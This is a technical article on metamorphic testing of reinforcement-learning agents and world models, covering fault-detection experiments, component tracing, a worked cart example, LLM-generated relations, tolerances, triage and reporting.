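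To measure how often the relations detect faults, the researchers damaged copies of each agent's network, for example by shuffling weights or disabling a layer. On average, each relation detected 84% of the 80 damaged agents in each task, and every damaged agent violated at least one relation. The relation that compares rewards from identical starts detected the most, 96% or 97% in each task. A companion paper, *Metamorphic Testing of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents with MDPMORPH*, describes a damaged agent that balanced the pole in one run but pushed the cart the wrong way in another run from the same start.

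The undamaged agents produced no false alarms because the training procedure loosened each tolerance whenever the original agent violated a relation, on the assumption that the original was correct. Tolerances set this way can't reveal a fault that the original agent already has, so Li and colleagues recommend them only for checking whether a later version has become worse.

The damaged agents were also easy to spot from their completion rates. The original pole-balancing agent completed 95% of its tasks, while the median damaged copy completed none. Across the three tasks, 231 of the 240 damaged agents had a lower completion rate than the original, so comparing completion rates would have flagged about 96% of them, as many as the best relation did. The experiment shows that the relations can detect a badly broken agent, but not that they add much when the tester can already measure success.

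### Tracing a violation to one part

When an agent's behaviour violates a relation, the tester can look for the cause by replacing one part of the computation at a time and keeping the rest. Suppose an agent of the kind described at the beginning, with an encoder, a dynamics network, a value network and a planner, looks one step ahead and receives no immediate reward. In the original room, it scores going left at 10 and going right at 8, so it goes left. In the mirrored room, it should go right, but it goes left again.

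| What the tester supplies in the mirrored room | Score for left | Score for right | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 8 | 7 | Left |
| The original scores, with left and right exchanged | 8 | 10 | Right |
| Latent states encoded from the true next images | 8 | 9.8 | Right |

In the second row, the planner chooses correctly when it has the correct scores, which rules out the planner as the source of the error. If it still went left, the fault would be in the planner, for instance in how it breaks ties or how many plans it samples.

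For the third row, the tester carries out each action in a simulator, encodes the resulting images, and gives the value network these latent states instead of the predicted ones. The error almost disappears, which suggests that the dynamics network caused it. If the score for going right had stayed at 7, the cause would be the encoder or the value network.

To tell whether the encoder or the value network causes a violation, the tester can keep the encoder fixed and train a new value network on its latent states, using outcomes measured in the simulator. If the new network also gives mirrored states different values, the encoder has probably lost information that matters, such as the position of a small object on one side. If the violation disappears, the old value network caused it.

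Replacing a part's output with the correct one can also mislead the tester. MuZero's value network learns partly from latent states predicted by the dynamics network, which can differ from states encoded from observations. Substituting encoded states may therefore give the value network unfamiliar inputs and make its estimates worse, even though the dynamics network caused the original error. Two faults can also cancel each other out, so that correcting one creates a new violation. To check, the tester can insert the suspected part's output from the faulty run into a run that satisfies the relation and see whether the violation appears.

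Without a simulator, the tester has the true next image only for the action in the recording. But *Beyond Simulation* (Schofield, Elmahgiubi and colleagues, 2025) showed that recordings are enough for some substitutions in models that simulate traffic. Such a model normally controls every vehicle in a scene. The researchers ran it again with one car following its recorded path, and checked whether the simulated traffic became less realistic. In one scene, the recorded car stopped at a yellow light and the simulated vehicle behind drove into it.

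If the traffic gets worse when one car follows its real path, the traffic simulation is at fault. If the other vehicles become more realistic, the model had probably been driving that one car badly. These are the results for three models, where a higher realism score is better:

| Model | Realism score | Traffic got worse | Other vehicles got more realistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| TrafficBots V1.5 | 0.662 | 16.7% of scenes | 6.4% |
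| GUMP | 0.702 | 35.6% | 6.3% |
| SMART | 0.746 | 0.6% | 0.2% |

GUMP has a better realism score than TrafficBots but fails this test twice as often. Schofield and colleagues then retrained TrafficBots with randomly chosen vehicles following their recorded paths. The share of scenes in which the traffic got worse fell from 16.7% to 7.2%, while the realism score hardly changed (0.655).

### Does consistency predict control?

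Nobody appears to have measured whether a world model's violation rate predicts how well an agent plans with it. Schofield and colleagues argue that an agent trained among vehicles that fail to react might learn not to stop at junctions, but they did not train one to test this. Valle and colleagues report figures that link violations to task failures, but for models that map images directly to movements.

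In *Rule-Guided Reinforcement Learning Policy Evaluation and Improvement*, Tappler, Lopez-Miguel and colleagues (2025) come closest to measuring how much reward an agent loses by being inconsistent. They extracted simple rules from trained policies for Pac-Man and simulated driving, such as "don't go north if there is a wall to the north". They then used symmetry to extend each rule to other directions or vehicles, forced the policies to obey the extended rules, and measured the change in reward.

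Most of the extended rules made no clear difference. Enforcing them one set at a time produced a statistically significant gain in 8% to 16% of cases in Pac-Man and 5% to 16% in driving. Randomly generated rules helped in at most 4% of cases in Pac-Man, but did better than the symmetry rules in three of the five driving tasks.

Combining the rules that helped raised the average reward in the largest Pac-Man level from 1,591 to 2,014, while training the original policy for twice as long left it at 1,552. In one driving task the average reward rose from 48 to 194, but in another it rose only from 11.5 to 12.7. Correcting a few inconsistencies can therefore matter much more than correcting the rest, and a violation rate does not show which ones matter. Some of the gain may also have come from enforcing the original rules more strictly, since the policies did not always follow them.

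WorldModelGym could supply half of the missing measurement. It runs a policy that already performs well in the real environment, but shows the policy only the world model's predictions. The world model's score is the share of its normal reward that the policy still earns. If a policy usually earns 200 and earns 150 this way, the model scores 0.75. The benchmark covers 125 tasks, but Reka's announcement gives no world-model scores and includes no metamorphic tests.

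This score would detect some faults that relations miss, such as the halved movements described earlier, because they would reduce the policy's reward. However, the policy in WorldModelGym never searches the model for a good plan, so the score doesn't measure the risk that a planner will exploit the model's errors.

A proper study would measure violations, this score, ordinary prediction error and planning success on the same set of models. Zholus and colleagues found that prediction error was strongly correlated with planning success, so violation rates would be worth measuring too only if they helped predict which models plan badly despite a low prediction error.

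## How would a tester build and judge a set of relations?

The example below is constructed. A cart runs along a straight, level, frictionless track. Its state is its position x in metres and its speed v in metres per second, with right as the positive direction, and a motor pushes it according to a command a between −1 and 1. For a step of a tenth of a second, the correct model is

v′ = v + 0.1a

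x′ = x + 0.1v′.

Four faulty models each change this in one way:

- Model A uses 0.08a instead of 0.1a.
- Model B adds 0.02 to v′.
- Model C adds 0.01x to v′.
- Model D returns the state unchanged.

The tester tries four relations:

- Shift: starting 5 m further along adds 5 m to x′ and leaves v′ the same.
- Mirror: reversing the signs of x, v and a reverses the signs of x′ and v′.
- Rest: if v and a are both zero, the state stays the same.
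- Response: from the same state, a = +1 gives a higher v′ than a = −1.

Take the source input x = 2, v = 1, a = 1, for which the correct v′ is 1.10. Models B and C both predict 1.12, so this prediction cannot distinguish them, but the relations can. Starting from x = 7, C predicts 1.17, which is 0.05 too high for the shift relation. For the mirrored input, B predicts −1.08, where the relation requires −1.12. The table shows the gaps in v′, with violations in bold:

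| Model | Shift | Mirror | Rest, at x = 2 | Response: v′ for a = +1 minus v′ for a = −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.20 |
| A | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.16 |
| B | 0 | **0.04** | **0.02** | 0.20 |
| C | **0.05** | 0 | **0.02** | 0.20 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 0 | **0** |

At x = 0, C would pass the rest test too, because its error there is zero.

### The model that passes

Model A passes every test because it is the correct model of a heavier cart. If the command sets the motor's force, a cart with 1.25 times the mass gains 0.08 m/s per step instead of 0.1, and it obeys the same four relations. To expose the error, the tester needs an anchor measurement, such as pushing the real cart from rest with a = 1. After one step, the cart's position differs from A's prediction by only 2 mm, which a cheap sensor could miss. After ten steps, the cart has moved 55 cm, while A predicts 44 cm. The measurement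 has to include a push because A predicts the motion of a coasting cart exactly.

Model B would be correct for a track that slopes down to the right by about 1.2 degrees, and model C for one that curves downwards on both sides of the middle. A violation therefore shows that the model is inconsistent with the tester's assumptions. If the real track slopes, B may be right and the mirror relation may be false.

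### A wall

If we add a wall at x = 3 with a buffer that stops the cart completely, a cart at x = 2.95 moving right at 1 m/s hits it within the step, so the correct v′ is 0. The mirrored cart starts at x = −2.95, moves left and hits nothing, so its correct v′ is −1. The correct model therefore violates the mirror relation by 1 m/s, which is 25 times the gap that exposed model B, so a large violation doesn't necessarily mean the model is wrong.

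If the model takes the wall's position as an input, the tester can mirror the wall too. Otherwise the relation needs a condition that keeps both carts away from the wall. A cart that starts at up to 2 m/s moves at most 21 cm in one step, so any start within 2.79 m of the middle is safe. Over ten steps it could move 2.55 m, so only starts within 45 cm of the middle are safe.

### A value estimate for the cart

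Suppose the correct value of a state is −|x|, so the cart does best near the middle. The estimate −|x| + 0.1x gives −1.8 at x = 2 and −2.2 at x = −2, so it fails the mirror test. The estimate −2|x| passes because it gives −4 at both points, although the correct value there is −2.

Doubling every value keeps the states in the right order but can still change the agent's choice once the planner adds immediate rewards. Suppose the agent can end up at x = 1 with no immediate reward, or at x = 2 with a one-off reward of 1.5, and the discount factor is 0.9. With the correct values, −|x|, the options score −0.9 and −0.3, so the second is better. With the doubled values, −2|x|, they score −1.8 and −2.1, so the agent picks the first. Comparing the estimate with a measured value at any one state other than x = 0 would expose the error.

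### The procedure

For a real system, the same work takes eight steps:

1. State the assumptions. For the cart, the track is level, uniform and frictionless, with a wall at x = 3.
2. Derive relations from the assumptions, and write down the conditions under which each one holds.
3. Check the relations on real data or a trusted simulator. Letting go of the real cart at a few points would reveal a slope.
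4. Seed faults, such as models A to D, and record which relations catch which faults.
5. Set tolerances from the variation between repeated runs and the accuracy that the task needs.
6. Run the relations on the model under test.
7. Triage the violations, which means sorting faults from false alarms.
8. Report the results, including the seeded faults that escaped.

### Relations from theory

Established theory is the safest source of relations. Li and Hai (2026), in *Falsification-Based Verification of LLM-Generated Optimization Models*, test programs that language models write to solve planning problems, such as finding the cheapest delivery schedule. Under optimisation theory, the role of each number in the problem determines how the best result may change when that number changes. More capacity, for example, cannot make the best result worse. Li and Hai check that a relation's conditions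 hold before using it, and count a violation only if the result moves in the forbidden direction by more than a small tolerance.

These relations flagged none of the correct models and caught 56.1% of the main kinds of error. An earlier method changes a number drastically and flags the model if the result moves by less than 5%. It flagged 54.9% of the same correct models, because changing capacity has no effect when there is capacity to spare.

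The zero false-alarm rate depends on having the right assumptions. Li and Hai had a language model work out each number's role from the text, then examined the flagged models that still gave the right answer. Only 23.2% of those flags came from genuine defects, and many of the others came from mistakes in reading the text.

They also prove that no relation can detect when an objective has been multiplied by a positive constant. In their setting this error is harmless because the best plan stays the same. The cart's −2|x| is the same kind of error, but it is harmless only if the planner never adds the value to anything else.

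### Relations from language models

A language model can propose relations quickly, but some will be plausible and false. For the cart, it might suggest that doubling the push doubles the new speed. This is true from rest, where raising a from 0.5 to 1 raises the new speed from 0.05 to 0.1. At v = 1, however, the same change raises it only from 1.05 to 1.1. A tester who checked the relation only on carts at rest would wrongly accept it.

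Early suggestions from language models were often too vague to use. In *Integrating Artificial Intelligence with Human Expertise*, Zhang, Towey and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4 to suggest five relations for a self-driving car's parking function. Experts gave them an average of 3.4 out of 5 for correctness and only 1.6 for novelty. GPT-3.5's relations averaged 3.2 for correctness. One of GPT-4's relations required the car to adjust its manoeuvre when obstacles are nearer or further away, and still park safely. A program can't check the first part until somebody defines "adjust", and the second part is a requirement on a single run, whereas a metamorphic relation compares runs.

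Language models give better results with more guidance. Zheng and colleagues describe a study of a program used in thermal-hydraulic safety design. The prompts explained metamorphic testing and asked the model to check its own work, and experts gave feedback. The model found all 44 relations that experts had identified, plus 24 more.

In *MR-Coupler*, Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) measured the validity of tests generated with four language models, the newest from 2025, for 100 Java methods. They counted a test as valid if it ran, related the results of at least two calls, and passed on the current version of the program. With direct prompting, 41% to 55% of the tests were valid. Most of the others didn't run or weren't metamorphic. Of the tests that ran and were metamorphic, 79% to 89% were valid.

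Their own method first finds pairs of related methods, such as encrypt and decrypt, and then shows the language model how other code uses them. This raised the share of valid tests to between 72% and 85%. When two people checked 100 of these tests by hand, they judged 89 correct and 8 wrong, and could not decide about 3.

Newer models still produce many false alarms. Naziri, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *A Multi-Domain Study on the Effectiveness of LLMs at Writing Property-Based Tests*, used Claude Opus 5 to write tests for ten large programs, including databases and compilers. A property-based test checks a stated property on many generated inputs, and 41% of these tests did so by comparing the output with another run or another program. Only 9 of 30 sampled failures were real with the better of two tools, which let the model run and revise its tests, and 4 of 30 were real with the simpler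 tool. With such small samples, the difference could be due to chance.

Most failures can be false alarms even when most of the relations are valid. Suppose 90 of 100 proposed relations are true and the program's faults violate four of them. If all ten false relations also fail, the tester sees 14 failures, and only four (29%) are real. A better program violates fewer true relations, so false relations cause a larger share of its failures.

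Sorting the failures can still be worthwhile. Naziri and colleagues filed 180 bug reports from the better tool's tests, of which 44 duplicated other people's reports. By publication, developers had confirmed 65 of the other 136 and rejected only 3. An earlier evaluation of the same tool, *Agentic Property-Based Testing* (2025), found that 56% of a sample of its reports described real bugs, but only 32% described real bugs worth reporting. Of the 21 reports with the highest scores, 18 described real bugs.

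### Filtering with seeded faults

Planted faults can help remove false relations. Xu and colleagues run each proposed test with several inputs on the original program and on copies with planted faults, and drop the test if it passes more often on the faulty copies. This reduced the false-alarm rate from 9.4% to 5.5%, but the number of real bugs found also fell, from 24 to 22 out of 50.

The filter assumes that the original program is correct, so a tester of a learned world model should use a trusted simulator or the real system as the original. If the tester used model B instead, the mirror relation would fail on every input, and the filter could discard it even though it exposes B's fault.

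### Finding the gaps in a set

Seeded faults also show what a set of relations misses. Suppose the tester adds a fifth faulty model in which friction removes 2% of the speed, so that v′ = 0.98v + 0.1a. It passes all four relations, because none of them changes only the speed. A fifth relation, boost, catches the fault. It requires that adding 2 m/s to the starting speed also adds 2 m/s to v′, but in the faulty model v′ rises by only 1.96 m/s.

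In *A semantic mutation metric for metamorphic relation adequacy in scientific computing programs*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in 12 small programs. They planted faults that each broke a particular property, such as conservation or monotonicity. Relations that tested the broken property caught an average of 27.5% of the faults, and relations that tested another property caught 6.1%. The comparison is imprecise because 45 of the 60 combinations of program and property caught nothing. It still suggests that testers should start by seeding the errors they fear most.

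*μPRL* (Thomas, Biagiola and colleagues, 2024) provides a tool for agents that learn from rewards, which plants faults modelled on real ones from software repositories. The tester also has to decide what counts as catching a fault, and *Mutation Testing of Deep Reinforcement Learning Based on Real Faults* (2023) shows that this choice can change which faults count as caught.

### Tolerances and redundancy

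With exact outputs, the shift and mirror relations look redundant for the original four faults, because the rest and response relations together catch B, C and D. With a tolerance of 0.03 m/s, the rest relation's gaps of 0.02 m/s no longer count as violations, so only the mirror relation catches B and only the shift relation catches C. A tester should therefore set the tolerance before dropping any relation.

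With a loose tolerance, a tester can still catch small errors by using larger changes or longer runs. Shifting the cart by 10 m instead of 5 m doubles C's gap to 0.10. If the tester leaves B's resting cart alone for ten steps, its speed drifts to 0.2 m/s.

Li, Yang and colleagues encountered this trade-off when they tested a neural network that solves a physics equation. The network's output should be zero at the boundary, but its training encouraged this without enforcing it, so the output was about 0.0005. The network failed the test at a tolerance of 0.0001, although it worked as designed, and passed at 0.001. The looser tolerance would also pass a genuine boundary error of the same size.

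### Running the tests

Terragni recommends starting with five to ten relations, rerunning them whenever the system changes, and watching for changes in the failure rate. For agents in simulators, Gross and colleagues built an open-source tool that wraps the simulator's reset and step functions, so a tester can change the starting state or the agent's observations and log every run.

If each run takes a lot of time or compute, the tester can use earlier results to choose which relation to try next. Spieker and Gotlieb (2019), in *Adaptive Metamorphic Testing with Contextual Bandits*, trained a program to pick the relation most likely to fail for each source input, while sometimes trying the others. They also searched for the smallest change that causes a violation. For model C with a tolerance of 0.03, the smallest such change is a shift of just over 3 m.

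Adaptive selection raises the violation rate by design, so a tester who wants to compare versions of a model should also run the same random sample of tests on each.

### Triage

The tester should first reproduce the violation, then confirm that the follow-up input meets the relation's conditions and that the measuring program read both outputs correctly. The tester can then question the assumptions. For example, if every mirror violation occurs near x = 3, the cause is more likely to be something at that end of the track than a fault in the model.

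Simplifying a failing input often reveals the cause. Property-based testing tools do this automatically by searching for a smaller input that still fails. Model B still violates the mirror relation when the tester sets x, v and a to zero. It then predicts a speed of 0.02 for a cart that nothing has pushed, which shows that the added constant is the cause.

When there are too many violations to examine, the tester has to sample them. *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing* (2025) describes choosing three at random for each combination of model, task and relation, so that relations with many violations don't dominate the sample. The tester should keep the results for each relation and task separate, since *LLMORPH* (2026), a paper on the tool used in that study, reports false-alarm rates from 0% to 70% depending on the relation and task.

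If a tester samples the same number of violations from each relation, a simple average can misstate the overall false-alarm rate. Suppose one relation has 900 violations, of which 70% are false alarms, and another has 100, all genuine. The simple average is 35%, but 63% of the 1,000 violations are false alarms. The tester has to weight each relation's false-alarm rate by its number of violations.

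People also disagree about what counts as a fault. In *Agentic Property-Based Testing*, the reviewers' initial agreement was 0.31 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Naziri and colleagues agreed on criteria first and reached 0.69, though they were judging different failures.

### What the report should contain

A report should let someone else repeat the test and disagree with its conclusions. For model B, with 100 starting states for each relation, it might look like this:

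| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Model and set-up | Model version, settings, random seed, software and hardware |
| Assumptions | Level, uniform, frictionless track with a wall at x = 3; the real cart stayed still at five points |
| Conditions | The cart cannot reach the wall in either run |
| Tolerance | 0.03 m/s, chosen before the test |
| Violations | Mirror: 100 of 100. Shift, rest, response and boost: 0 of 100 each. No failed or unmeasured runs |
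| Example | From x = 2, v = 1, a = 1, v′ is 1.12; from the mirrored input it is −1.08 instead of −1.12 |
| Triage | 10 violations examined, no false alarms |
| Seeded faults | 4 of 5 caught; the wrong mass escaped |
| Anchor measurement | After ten steps from rest with a = 1, the cart had moved 0.55 m; the model predicted 0.66 m |
| Not tested | Collisions with the wall |

The tester should also report how large the gaps are. Model B has no rest violations at this tolerance, but its gap is 0.02 in the same direction every time, which random noise would not produce.

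The report should state the causes of any false alarms, because each cause needs a different remedy. *LGMT* (2026), which tests how language models reason, defines a false report rate as the share of inspected violations that are false. It separates cases where rewording changed the meaning of a question from cases where the test program misread the answer. The first kind needs a better way to make follow-up inputs, and the second needs a correction to the test code.
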